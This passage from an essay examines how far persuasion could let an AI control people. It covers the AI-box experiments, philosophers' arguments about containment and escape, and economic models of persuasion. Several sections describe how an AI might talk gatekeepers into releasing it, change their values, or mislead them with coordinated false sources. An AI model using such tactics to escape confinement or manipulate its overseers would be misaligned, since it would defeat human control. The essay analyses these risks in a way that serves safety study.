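A persuader can steer this imaginary contrarian either way, but few real people fit the omnipotence claim as well as he does. Scriven called it "a fairly trivial feat" for a man to learn to answer the stimulus "You will do A" by doing B. The person who has firmly decided on left is the easiest of the four to predict, yet neither announcement can make him turn right. Nobody can predict the coin-flipper, and nobody can steer him either, because the message doesn't change his odds of turning left or right.

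A contrarian with more than two options is harder to control. Suppose he has ten, ranks them in a fixed order, and takes the best one that nobody has predicted aloud. He takes his second choice if the persuader predicts his favourite, and his favourite if the persuader predicts anything else. Announced predictions alone can therefore get him to do only two of the ten things.

A cleverer contrarian, like Scriven's, would ask what the persuader really expects. When he hears "left", he may suspect that the persuader wants him to go right, and turn left after all. The persuader then has to know how many steps ahead the contrarian will think. If that number is always the same, the persuader can learn it and choose the announcement to suit. If the contrarian can't tell how far ahead the persuader is thinking, he is safest flipping a coin.

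Most people are contrary only some of the time, for instance when they discover that someone is trying to manipulate them. This reaction helps protect them, but a persuader can also exploit it. A persuader who wants a committee member to vote yes could make it seem that someone else is manipulating her into voting no.

Elections show the same difference between accurate prediction and control. Scriven discusses the economist Herbert Simon's result that a pollster can sometimes publish a forecast that allows for its own effect on voters and still comes true. Suppose a candidate's supporters get complacent when the polls look good, so that a published forecast of *x*% leads to a vote of 70 − 0.25*x*%. A forecast of 56% then comes true. But a pollster who wanted the candidate to lose could announce 90%, which would be badly wrong but would reduce the candidate's vote to 47.5%.

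Scriven objected that Simon's method can fail when voters' behaviour changes abruptly at a certain forecast figure, for example when some of a candidate's supporters desert as soon as a forecast shows the candidate winning. There may then be no forecast that comes true. The pollster could still decide the result by choosing whether to announce a figure above or below 50%, provided enough voters switch.

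The paradox therefore limits what a predictor can correctly tell a person about their own future behavior, but it doesn't limit the predictor's control over them. To be safe from a persuader, a person needs to make some decisions that don't depend on what the persuader tells them. Being unpredictable or doing the opposite of what is expected is not reliable protection.

### Instability, noise and computing power

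Physical limits, such as instability, might still keep a persuader from working out how a target will react. In *Does the progress of Physical Science tend to give any advantage*, an essay he read in Cambridge in 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a system unstable if a tiny difference in its present state can make a substantial difference later. He argued that we can't predict what such a system will do if we know its present state only approximately.

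Measuring the brain more accurately does little to extend a forecast of its activity. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in the forecast doubled every tenth of a second. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about one second, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measurements a million times more accurate would extend it by about two seconds.

Brain cells do seem sensitive enough for this to matter. MacKay (1985), in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, described how a typical cell's probability of firing depends on the precise timing and arrangement of hundreds or thousands of incoming signals. This could well prevent anyone from predicting exact movements, such as the path a finger will take ten minutes from now.

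Broad choices are easier to predict than exact movements, because a huge number of different brain states lead to the same choice. Milgram's experimenter couldn't have predicted the exact path of a participant's finger to the next switch, but he could be fairly confident that it would get there. Similarly, London will almost certainly be warmer in July than in January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature on a particular afternoon six months away. Instability matters for broad choices mainly when someone is nearly undecided, so that a small disturbance can tip them either way.

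Noise adds to the difficulty, because if brain cells fire partly by chance, even a perfect measurement would only give the odds of what happens next. In his breakfast essay, MacKay suggested that chance events in the brain might show up as "a new and unbidden idea", or affect which facts a person thinks of while making a difficult decision. This kind of noise could change a broad choice, such as whether to take a job, as well as the exact movements involved in accepting it.

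Noise can also count directly against the omnipotence claim. If every message leaves a 5% chance that a stray thought will stop the target from acting, no single message can work 99 times in 100. But nobody knows of a fixed percentage that applies to all decisions, and the chance may be far smaller for a person with a firm habit or a strong motive. Noise is therefore a good reason to expect occasional failures, but not to think that most attempts would fail.

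Computing power is a more practical obstacle. If the persuader speaks ten times in a conversation and has ten possible remarks each time, there are 10^10 possible conversations, even if the target's reply to each remark is certain. If each conversation lasts ten minutes, simulating all of them at normal speed would take about 190,000 years of computer time. A persuader could run many simulations at once and drop unpromising branches early, but would still need a machine that can simulate a brain.

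This kind of search requires too many resources to be practical for now. But people can still forecast broad choices, and they do so all the time without simulating anything. A wife may know that her husband will order the fish, and statistical models can forecast some choices without any information about neurons. Forecasts are harder when people are working against each other. *Explaining the Unpredictable* observes that major institutions exist largely to deal with the instability that conflict creates, and that we would need them much less if such conflicts were predictable.

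### Can anyone copy a brain's state?

A persuader with unlimited computing power would still need the right data about a person. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explored the possibility that physics prevents anyone from getting it. Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring one generally disturbs it. If a person's choices depended on details this fine, no scanner could collect everything a predictor needs without changing the person.

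A predictor could still calculate the odds under ordinary quantum randomness. Aaronson was interested in a deeper unpredictability, where nobody can work out reliable odds. He called it Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty without them. He speculated that it could arise if some quantum states had survived undisturbed since the early universe and the brain amplified their effects enough to influence decisions.

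The argument rests on a long chain of assumptions, and Aaronson said he remained sceptical of the overall picture himself. It fails if choices depend only on larger features of the brain, such as which cells are connected and how strongly, because a good enough scanner could record those as ordinary data. Neuroscientists would have to find out which details of the brain affect choices.

If Aaronson's picture were right, no predictor, however powerful, could predict a person's exact movements or some finely balanced choices. It could still be possible to predict that a hungry man will eat lunch. A reader of Aaronson's blog asked whether the predictor would fail if the subject could learn its program and current state through the senses. This is the case of Scriven's contrarian, who would still be easy to steer if he did the opposite of whatever he was told.

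### Steering without forecasting

A persuader may not need to forecast much if it can watch the target and adjust. A thermostat works this way. It switches the heating on when the room falls below, say, 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. It can correct for cold weather or an open window without predicting either or detecting which one cooled the room.

In the same way, a salesman doesn't have to know beforehand whether a customer will worry about the price or the colour. He can mention the car, watch her face, and talk about whichever seems to bother her. Instability and noise do him much less harm because he can notice and correct small errors before they grow. His target model has to be good enough to suggest which remark will help next, but it doesn't have to forecast the whole conversation.

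Conversation creates its own prediction problem. MacKay pointed out in 1985 that when two people are in genuine dialogue, each forms a picture of the other's goals, and each picture affects what the other thinks and does next. Neither can have a complete description of their shared future that is true whatever they think of it. So a persuader who joins a conversation has to predict its own reactions as well as the target's. It can avoid most of this problem by waiting to see what the target says.

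The writer of a fixed message, such as a letter or a recorded speech, gets none of this help. The writer has to anticipate the reader's mood, doubts and interruptions, and can't change the next sentence if the reader misunderstands one. Bryan Caplan's ten words are a message of this kind, and about the hardest version of the task anyone could set.

Feedback can greatly improve a persuader's chances. Suppose an attempt at persuasion has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and all ten must succeed. A fixed message succeeds about 35% of the time. If the persuader can see each failure and retry that step once with the same chance, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole attempt about 90% of the time. Assuming the same chance on the retry favors the persuader, because someone who has just refused is often less likely to agree to a second request, and some refusals end the conversation.

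Feedback also can't give a persuader influence he doesn't have. A thermostat connected only to a heater can't cool a room in a heatwave, however accurate its thermometer is. Likewise, seeing every refusal doesn't help a persuader whose target has decided to refuse whatever the message.

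## The AI in a box and the first objections (2002 to 2017)

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky found a way to test part of the question by having two people act it out in a chat room, with one of them pretending to be the AI.

Yudkowsky kept hearing a proposal that developers could seal a powerful AI in a box, with one channel to its programmers, until it convinced them it was safe. In *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a post to a mailing list about the future of AI, he objected that no amount of security on the box would help, because "Humans are not secure." He thought an AI much more intelligent than its keepers would make them want to let it out. People who favoured the box replied that they could always say no, and that they couldn't imagine any words that would change that.

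The plan is to release the AI if it shows that it is safe, so the gatekeeper (the person who decides whether to release it) must be open to persuasion. A gatekeeper who refuses whatever the AI types is secure, but would never release an AI that had shown it was safe. The developers need someone who can be persuaded only by good evidence.

### The rules

Yudkowsky offered to play the AI against people who were sure they could refuse to let it out. He and the other player, the gatekeeper, would talk for at least two hours in a private text chat. The gatekeeper could resolve beforehand to believe anything, and Yudkowsky would pay $10 if he was still in the box at the end. The first two games had no agreed rules beyond the minimum time and secrecy. After the second, Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules and said he had followed those for the AI player in both games.

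The AI player can promise a cure for cancer inside the story, but can't make real threats or offers, such as promising $100 after the game. To win, the AI player has to get the gatekeeper to let the AI out knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing the right words doesn't count, nor does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. In one later game, the AI player lost even though the AI was already out by any sensible standard. By the end, it had obtained the medical databases of 500 American hospitals, constant video from people's phones, and the release of tiny robots into the atmosphere.

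The gatekeeper has to keep talking until time is up, but doesn't have to argue well. Yudkowsky allowed "logic, illogic, simple refusal to be convinced" and even dropping out of character. But the AI player decides the result of every test the gatekeeper runs, so if the AI hands over a cancer cure, the player can say that it works. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the player can announce that a week has gone by. The gatekeeper can't ask friends for help or refer the matter to a committee.

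Michael Wiik, another member of the mailing list, thought these rules were ridiculous because the AI player could lie about following them. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules, and that only the gatekeeper can announce the release. An AI player could cheat only with the gatekeeper's consent, and Yudkowsky thought that getting that consent would itself show something.

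### Who let the AI out

Yudkowsky played five games and got out of the box in three of them.

| Gatekeeper | Stakes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan Russell (March 2002) | Yudkowsky pays $10 if he fails | Release |
| David McFadzean (July 2002) | Yudkowsky pays $20 if he fails | Release |
| Carl Shulman | Gatekeeper pays a much larger sum for a release | Release |
| Russell Wallace | Gatekeeper pays a much larger sum for a release | No release |
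| D. Alex | Gatekeeper pays a much larger sum for a release | No release |

After the first two games, people began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could get them to release him. He accepted three of these challenges after checking that the players could afford to lose. In 2002 his policy was to play only people who really wanted to rely on a box and couldn't imagine being talked out of it, but he thought the later challengers were mostly curious. He won once, lost twice and then stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

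Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, later said he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see how Yudkowsky did it. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive from outside the game to win, such as money or reputation. The results fit this explanation, but there are very few of them. Even if the gatekeepers' motives made no difference, Yudkowsky's two losses would have come against those same two players one time in ten.

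Other people have done worse in the AI's role. A player who goes by Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013, then reported two victories in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage won one game as gatekeeper, against an AI player with the username Fjoelsvider, and the other as the AI, when a gatekeeper with the username SoundLogic opened the box. Yudkowsky's rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse Facebook during the game. Tuxedage had banned both before playing SoundLogic, so that victory was over a gatekeeper who had agreed to pay attention.

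So many people then wanted to play that Tuxedage set a price of $300 a game, plus $450 for a win. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage reports playing two of the highest bidders in September 2013 and losing to both. One of them, Alexei, had commented after the SoundLogic game that it isn't hard to say no. SoundLogic had been unable to imagine what sort of argument might work. Both seem to have started out unable to see how they could lose, but SoundLogic did lose.

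Tuxedage had now won one of four games as the AI. Even before the last two losses, Tuxedage considered a win for the AI an exception and knew of hardly any besides Yudkowsky's.

People still play the game occasionally. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, from early 2024, a software engineer describes releasing a housemate named Ra after about four hours, with no money at stake. The engineer had at first dismissed the game as a waste of time because losing seemed impossible. Several readers offered to bet that they would hold out. One offered $10,000 against $1,000 and predicted that nobody would accept.

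Another reader had once won as gatekeeper without writing it up, and wondered how many others had done the same. Unreported wins could badly distort the record. Suppose 100 pairs play and five gatekeepers give in. If all five of those games appear online, but only five of the 95 refusals do, it will look as though half of all gatekeepers open the box.

### What one release shows

Yudkowsky wanted to refute people who said that no AI could persuade them by text if they didn't want to be persuaded. If even one such person released the AI, as reported, then firmly deciding to refuse doesn't guarantee that a person will refuse, and being unable to imagine a persuasive message is poor evidence that none exists. Students made a similar mistake when they underestimated how many of Milgram's volunteers would go to 450 volts.

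In the terms of the omnipotence claim, a release shows that some message m once led at least one person p to take one particular action a. It doesn't show whether the same conversation would work on that person again, whether that person could have been talked into anything else, or whether any message would have worked on Wallace or D. Alex.

Yudkowsky's five games, of which he won three and lost two, give a little evidence about how often gatekeepers give in. If gatekeepers like his gave in only 1% of the time, the chance of three or more releases would be about one in 100,000. If he could find a message for each gatekeeper that worked 99% of the time, the chance of two or more losses would be about one in 1,000. Both calculations treat the games as independent. The results count heavily against the idea that such people almost never give in, and against the idea that Yudkowsky could make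 any of them give in.

The usual argument from Yudkowsky's games is that if a human can talk his way out of the box in a couple of hours, a superintelligence with more time and knowledge should do much better. That is reasonable to expect with Russell, McFadzean and Shulman, who opened the box for a human. For the players who kept it shut, the argument assumes that a more intelligent persuader could have persuaded them, and a game in which a human plays the AI can't test that.

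The game handicaps the AI in some ways and favours it in others. A real AI could be far more capable than any human player and might talk to the same employee for months. It would also be free to escape by trickery. But a real employee can stop talking, ask a colleague, or have someone check the cancer cure. The employee's decision would also have real consequences, whereas letting a housemate out of an imaginary box endangers nobody.

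Some readers concluded from Yudkowsky's losses that people guarding a real AI would hold firm, since they would have much more to lose than a bet. Shulman, who had opened the box himself when he played the game, agreed that this was a serious difference, but pointed out that a real AI could also offer real benefits, so the reasons to release it would grow too. He still supported boxes as a precaution that takes little effort and might help, especially for systems only modestly beyond human intelligence. He said the game provided only "a bit of evidence".

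SoundLogic later reconsidered and no longer stood by the decision, but described going through a phase of wanting to let the AI out. With a real AI, that temporary willingness would be enough for it to escape.

Yudkowsky suggested trying the game with committees, and the result would depend heavily on the committee's rules. Suppose each of three gatekeepers, deciding independently, would release the AI 60% of the time, which was Yudkowsky's own success rate. If all three have to agree, the AI gets out about 22% of the time. If any one of them can release it alone, it gets out about 94% of the time. Real committee members wouldn't be independent, because one who had been persuaded could help persuade the others, and one who was suspicious could warn them.

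A commenter on the 2024 game made a related comparison to prison. Prisoners have many chances to talk to their guards, and guards very rarely let them out. But guards have colleagues and procedures, and can go to prison themselves for helping someone escape. Their record is a good reason to give a gatekeeper similar safeguards, but it is weaker evidence of how a guard would act when alone with an unusually persuasive person.

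AI developers mostly didn't confine their systems to a box. According to the 2024 account, OpenAI and Google gave their systems internet access within months of launching them. But employees still read what a model writes and decide whether to approve it for release, and one commenter worried that these employees are too confident that nobody could talk them into a bad decision.

### The secret transcripts

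Yudkowsky has never published the conversations. In another post from July 2002, he explained that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them. This worry is fair because an AI player can tailor the messages to one gatekeeper, so a reader who finds them unconvincing learns little about what the same player would have said to someone else.

He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives complete control of a computer, so the phrase suggests one message that works on everybody. He was probably joking. He later said that he had used no special trick and had done it the hard way, which fits his two losses better. Tuxedage doesn't believe in an easy, universal trigger either, but thinks there may be a difficult one for each person.

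The secrecy makes the results hard to interpret, because outsiders can't rule out that the AI player won in a way that wouldn't work for a real AI. A gatekeeper who worried about AI risk might have agreed to announce a release because the publicity would make others take the risk seriously. Or the AI player might have offered a bribe he could afford that was large enough to make up for a little embarrassment. Yudkowsky says he bribed nobody and kept to the spirit of the game. But readers have only the players' word for this, and even an honest gatekeeper could have released the AI for a reason that applied only because it was a game.

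People can check this without publishing anything. A commenter on the 2024 game suggested letting a trusted third party read the log and answer a few questions, such as whether a bribe was involved. Someone did read the log of the SoundLogic game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. In 2002, the cryptographer Hal Finney proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so everyone could see how firmly the gatekeeper meant to refuse.

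The 2024 players had a more personal reason for secrecy. One of them said things unfit for a public forum, and thought the conversation would have gone differently if they had expected to publish it. That is easy to believe, but showing the conversation only to a trusted reader would solve much of the problem.

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. Anecdotes are enough to refute the claim that nobody would ever let the AI out, but they are very weak support for any claim about everybody.

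### Philosophers on talking as a route to power

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered keeping an AI in a simulated world that nothing could leak out of. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe the AI to learn anything from it, and what they observe affects them. They will presumably also be able to give it access to the real world if they choose.

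Chalmers used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any human and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He thought an AI+ in contact with people could tell them about the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save in the coming months. An AI++ could reverse-engineer human psychology and work out which messages were likely to get it released, so he thought it would get out if it wanted to. It might not need a conversation, because it could learn about people from their writings and behave in ways that made its observers let it out. He therefore advised developers to keep information about humans from reaching the AI, as well as preventing the AI from getting out.

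Chalmers moved rather quickly from the claim that an AI could understand people to the claim that it could get what it wants from them. Even an AI with a perfect model of a particular person might find that the person would refuse whatever it said. His conclusion is still plausible, because the AI in his example needs only one kind of action and may have a long time to try many observers. He also thought that keeping a new AI in a virtual world was almost certainly safer than giving it a body, and that the prospects for containment were better with early systems than with an AI++.

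In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom counted social manipulation among an AI's possible superpowers. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, he thought a system that was very good at AI research could use that skill to build the social skills it lacked. If so, an AI with poor social skills today might later improve them, and testing them once wouldn't be enough.

Bostrom didn't claim that any of this amounted to total control. When the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the book, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, replied that Bostrom never says intelligence can produce "omnipotence". It gave the example of humans, who have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power is limited. But people control chimpanzees by physical means, such as fences and tranquilliser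 darts, rather than by persuasion.

### Einstein's cat

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, based an objection on that kind of case in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he published on his site Idle Words. He doubted that any sufficiently intelligent being can simulate a less intelligent one, however differently their minds work. He said Stephen Hawking could have spent his whole career studying feline motivation and still not been able to talk his cat into a carrier. Cegłowski thought Hawking's disability made the comparison fairer, because an AI on a server would have no body and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted.

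Cegłowski then imagined the same cat with Einstein, who could at least try to pick it up. But that would be a contest of strength in which Einstein's intelligence wouldn't help, and the cat would do fairly well. He concluded that if the gap in intelligence is big enough, an AI may be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like cats.

This is a good objection to the assumption that being much more intelligent than someone is enough to command them. There is almost nothing an owner can get a cat to do through speech alone, and being more eloquent wouldn't change that.

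The best reply, from Matthew Gray in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), is that humans aren't cats. People are far more social and routinely act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so a person is easier than a cat to persuade, hire or blackmail through text alone. An AI that needed a cat in a carrier could pay someone online to put it there. Gray also thought Einstein could get the cat into the carrier without force if he had time to train it with rewards, as Skinner trained his pigeons.

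Cegłowski's own talk offers some support for Gray, since it describes speech affecting him in a way it could never affect a cat. He called himself "an incredibly persuadable person" and recalled listening to a radio show about conspiracy theories while driving home through the Vermont woods at night. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight because he was sure a UFO was about to abduct him.

But language also protects people. We can warn a gatekeeper that the next visitor will lie, and get them to promise to ask a colleague first, neither of which we can do with a cat. Because people can act on abstract ideas, a gatekeeper can also treat a very persuasive argument for opening the box as a reason for suspicion. Gray is right that words can influence people in a way they can't influence cats, but his reply doesn't settle how much words can get people to do.

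Cegłowski's doubt about understanding also still partly holds. Even a highly intelligent AI might have a poor model of the humans it was trying to persuade if its mind were very alien. Chalmers had pointed out, though, that an AI could learn human psychology from human texts. People have left an enormous written record of what they want, fear and fall for, which Hawking did not have for cats.

### Three things "hacking a human" can mean

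People in these debates often said that an AI might "hack" a human, and they didn't all mean the same thing. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, separated three meanings in *Hacking humans* (2017):

- The AI convinces, tricks or forces a person to take a specific action.
- The AI changes a person's values, so that the person prefers certain outcomes.
- The AI overwhelms a person's independence completely and turns them into a "weak subagent" of itself.

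A gatekeeper who opens the box has taken a specific action and may soon regret it, as SoundLogic did. The Chinese captors of the 1950s got their prisoners to take many specific actions but rarely changed their values for long. The omnipotence claim requires control over every action a person can take, so it comes closest to the complete loss of independence. Nothing in the reports of the AI-box games resembles that.

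Armstrong drew the distinction to be exact about safeguards. He had proposed a way of using humans as a "truth channel" for an AI. He thought that, with reasonable precautions, this method could withstand an AI that could get specific actions out of people or change their values, but not one that could take them over entirely.

A commenter objected that people have always done these things to one another, and asked what was special about an AI. One answer was that people judge methods of influence partly by how well they work. A quiet, rational chat for twenty minutes seems fine, while keeping someone awake for twenty days and repeating the same thing to them is brainwashing. An AI might be able to get the same results from the chat, and then the chat's harmless look would no longer be reassuring.

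The same discussion produced a formal test. If an AI working under certain conditions can convince any human of any belief, then those conditions don't constrain its power, and the beliefs people form under them are unlikely to track the truth. Another commenter pointed out that conditions could pass this test and still be inadequate. An AI that could convince its gatekeeper of only one false belief, that it was safe to release, would still get out.

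## How far a listener who reasons can be moved (2011 to 2024)

Everyone who played gatekeeper in the AI-box game knew that the AI wanted to get out whether or not it was safe. Economists have worked out how a sensible listener should treat what such a speaker says, and how much influence the speaker can still have. Their theorems quantify how much persuasion is possible when the listener makes no mistakes, but they can't settle what real people will do because they assume idealised listeners.

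### When talk is cheap

Economists call talk "cheap" when the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. Suppose a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted and can say whatever he likes. If the word "guilty" were enough to make the judge convict, he would say it about every defendant. She would then learn nothing from the word, so she does best to ignore it.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, shows that cheap talk can't carry any useful information when whatever the speaker gains the listener loses, or when the listener has two possible actions and the speaker always wants the same one. An AI that wants its box opened, whether or not it is safe, is in the second situation, so its promise that it is safe gives the listener no useful information unless someone can check it.

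When a speaker and a listener want some of the same things, as most do, talk can inform the listener, but only roughly. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved this in *Strategic Information Transmission*, the paper that founded the subject. In their model, the speaker reports only which range the truth falls in, and the listener does better when their aims are closer.

For example, suppose an engineer knows what a repair should cost, and the manager knows only that every amount up to £1 million is equally likely. The engineer wants the manager to spend £100,000 more than the right amount. If the manager trusted exact figures, the engineer would add £100,000 to them. But the engineer can honestly say whether the right amount is above or below £300,000, and the manager then spends the middle of that range, £650,000 or £150,000. If the right amount is exactly £300,000, the engineer would like £400,000,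 which is equally far from both. The engineer prefers the manager to spend £150,000 if the right amount is lower and £650,000 if it is higher, so has no reason to lie. An engineer who wanted an extra £250,000 or more couldn't credibly give even this rough information.

### A prosecutor who designs the investigation

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied a speaker who can't lie but can choose what evidence the listener will see. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a probability. In their example, a prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, and must by law report the full results. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

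The judge starts out believing that a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and she convicts if that chance rises to at least 50%. She acquits everyone if the prosecutor investigates nothing, and she convicts the 30 defendants in every 100 who are guilty if he runs a perfect investigation.

He can do better with a less accurate investigation, one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three sevenths of the innocent ones:

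| Out of 100 defendants | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants in the middle column are guilty, so when the judge sees that result, she thinks guilt is exactly 50% likely and convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

The judge has reasoned correctly, but the investigation hasn't made her right more often. If she had acquitted everyone without it, she would have been right 70 times. With it, she is right about 30 guilty people and 40 innocent ones, which is also 70. The prosecutor has made the investigation just informative enough to change her decision.

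One constraint stops him from getting more than 60 convictions. The average of the judge's later beliefs has to equal the belief she started with. In this case, she ends up at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

If the listener expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she would already have a reason to raise it before seeing any. So evidence that could make her more confident must also be able to make her less confident. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only limit correct reasoning puts on the prosecutor. If the evidence he needs exists, he can design an investigation that produces any spread of beliefs whose average equals her starting belief.

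### The ceiling

The same constraint gives a limit for any target who reasons correctly. Let p be the probability the target now gives to an action being right, and let t be the higher probability at which they would take it. Let q be the chance that the persuader gets them to t or above. No belief can be below zero, so the average of the later beliefs is at least q × t. That average has to equal p, so:

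q × t ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ p/t

For the judge, p/t is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, so the prosecutor's investigation was the best possible.

If someone thinks there is a 0.001 chance that an action is right, and would take it only at 0.99 or higher, the persuader's chance of success is at most 0.001/0.99, or about one in 990. With ε at 0.01, the omnipotence claim requires a 99% chance of success. For that, a person with the same threshold would already have to think the action was at least 98% likely to be right.

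The ceiling is an average over cases where the action is right and cases where it is wrong. Honest evidence can work every time when the action is right, as it does with guilty defendants, but a persuader pushing a wrong action has much worse odds. If there are a million situations like the one just described, the action is right in 1,000 of them and wrong in 999,000. For the target's 99% confidence to be justified, the action must be right in at least 99 of every 100 cases where they act. They can therefore act in at most about ten of the wrong cases, or about one in 99,000.

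The omnipotence claim also requires the persuader to be able to make the same person refuse. To get whichever verdict he chose 99% of the time, a prosecutor would need a judge who started out between 49.5% and 50.5% sure of the defendant's guilt. Below that range he couldn't get a conviction reliably enough, and above it he couldn't get an acquittal reliably enough. The range is one percentage point wide whatever the judge's threshold for convicting. So a persuader can have this two-way control over a target who reasons correctly only if the target is almost exactly undecided.

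A longer conversation doesn't raise the ceiling on persuasion, because even several months of talking count as one big investigation. Even if the target acts as soon as their belief reaches t, their belief averaged over all possible outcomes must still equal p. Feedback can only help the persuader get closer to the ceiling.

Being free to lie doesn't help a persuader either, as long as the target knows he may be lying. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that their honest prosecutor does at least as well as he would under any other rules of communication. Being unable to lie helps him because it gives the judge a reason to listen.

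### How real people differ from the judge

This limit on persuasion assumes a listener who updates their beliefs correctly, knows how the persuader chooses what to reveal, and has goals that stay the same throughout the conversation. A persuader can exceed it by finding someone who doesn't meet one of these conditions.

When several sources agree, people often treat them as independent even when they aren't, and so update their beliefs incorrectly. Economists call this correlation neglect. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) proved that a persuader with enough sources can lead a listener who makes this error to almost any belief, with a probability approaching certainty.

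Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a reader checks three newspapers, each of which is right two thirds of the time. Someone who secretly controls all three wants to mislead the reader. Half the time, all three papers print the truth. The other half, two print the falsehood and one the truth. Each paper is still right two thirds of the time, so the reader could check any one paper's record and find nothing odd. When the papers split, the reader goes with the majority and ends up 67% confident in the falsehood.

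This fools the reader half the time. With a single paper, the persuader could fool the reader at most a third of the time, and Levy and colleagues give an arrangement of ten sources that does so two thirds of the time. A reader who understood the scheme would never be fooled, because whenever the papers disagreed, the minority would be right.

This result comes closer than anything else in the economics of persuasion to proving the omnipotence claim, but it is about beliefs. Controlling what someone believes about the facts won't make them do something they wouldn't do under any set of facts. Levy and colleagues also describe their result as a worst case, since the listener suspects no connection at all between the sources and the persuader may need a great many sources. It is still a good reason to worry about one AI that writes under many names.

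A target can also be wrong about how the persuader chooses what to report. If the judge believes the prosecutor runs perfect tests and reports them honestly, but he reports "guilty" every time, she will convict everyone. Over many trials she would notice that far more than 30% of defendants seemed guilty, but someone who makes a single decision has no such record to check.

Persuaders can exploit a similar mistake without hiding or inventing anything. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) describe an investor considering an entrepreneur's sixth company. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. If all six have the same chance of success, and the investor began with no idea what it was, the investor should give the sixth a 57% chance. The entrepreneur suggests that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. That raises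 the estimate to 80%.

In the example, the entrepreneur's story is false but fits the record better than the truth does. The chance of seeing exactly those five results is 8.3% if the story is right, and 1.7% if the chance of success is the same throughout. An investor who picks the explanation that fits best will pick the wrong one. That investor forgets that the entrepreneur made up the story after seeing the results, and could have told a different one if the results had been different.

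This kind of persuasion has its own limit, because a story that makes the known facts unsurprising also gives the listener little reason to change their mind. As Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out, nobody could convince you that a player is the next LeBron James because he made one free throw. If that were a sign of such talent, made free throws would have to be extremely rare, and you know they aren't. So the persuader needs facts that are open to several readings. Competition also helps the listener somewhat, because it pushes rival persuaders towards stories that fit the facts so well that they barely change anyone's beliefs. But a persuader with several listeners does better by telling each a different story in private, which a chatbot can easily do.

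The assumption about fixed wants matters most for extreme actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow leave out payments, threats and anything else that changes what the target stands to gain or lose. These lower the threshold t, and loyalty, fear or anger might too. For the person who starts at 0.001, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.1 raises the ceiling only to 1%. A 99% chance of success would need a threshold of about 0.001, so the person would have to be willing to act while still almost certain that the action is wrong. Some of Milgram's volunteers may have been in that state when they kept pressing the switches. If a target reasons correctly and starts out very sure that an action is wrong, a persuader has to change what the target wants, because information alone will almost never be enough.

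It is also often unclear what p is. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, who applied the model to persuasive AI in a post also called *Bayesian persuasion*, expects that listing all the states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. The judge has only two possibilities to consider and has considered both, but a gatekeeper may never have considered the one an AI brings up in the third hour of a conversation, so there is no earlier belief for the later ones to average out to. The ceiling gives little protection there, and this is probably how clever people often get talked into strange things.

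### How hard is it to find the right facts?

The models so far ignore the computation needed to find the best message. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, asked how much it would take. In his model, the persuader knows a set F of true facts and decides which of them to mention. Each fact rules out some of the ways the world could be. The problem is to decide whether F has a subset R that would raise the listener's belief in a claim E to at least a given threshold t, so that P(E | R) ≥ t.

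The persuader can't score each fact separately and mention the best ones, because each fact can change the meaning of the others. A suspect's presence at the railway station at midnight looks bad until the jury hears that he works there. With 100 facts, there are about 10^30 possible selections.

Checking a selection is quick, because you only have to calculate the belief it would produce. Wojtowicz argued that finding one that works is NP-hard. If so, a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a huge range of other problems whose answers are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast method for those. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but the question was still publicly open in late November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

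Wojtowicz's proof relied on a puzzle called exact cover, which is known to be NP-hard. In this puzzle, you have some objects and a list of groups of them, and you have to decide whether you can pick groups so that every object is in exactly one of the groups you picked. He tried to turn each such puzzle into a persuasion problem that has a solution only when the puzzle does.

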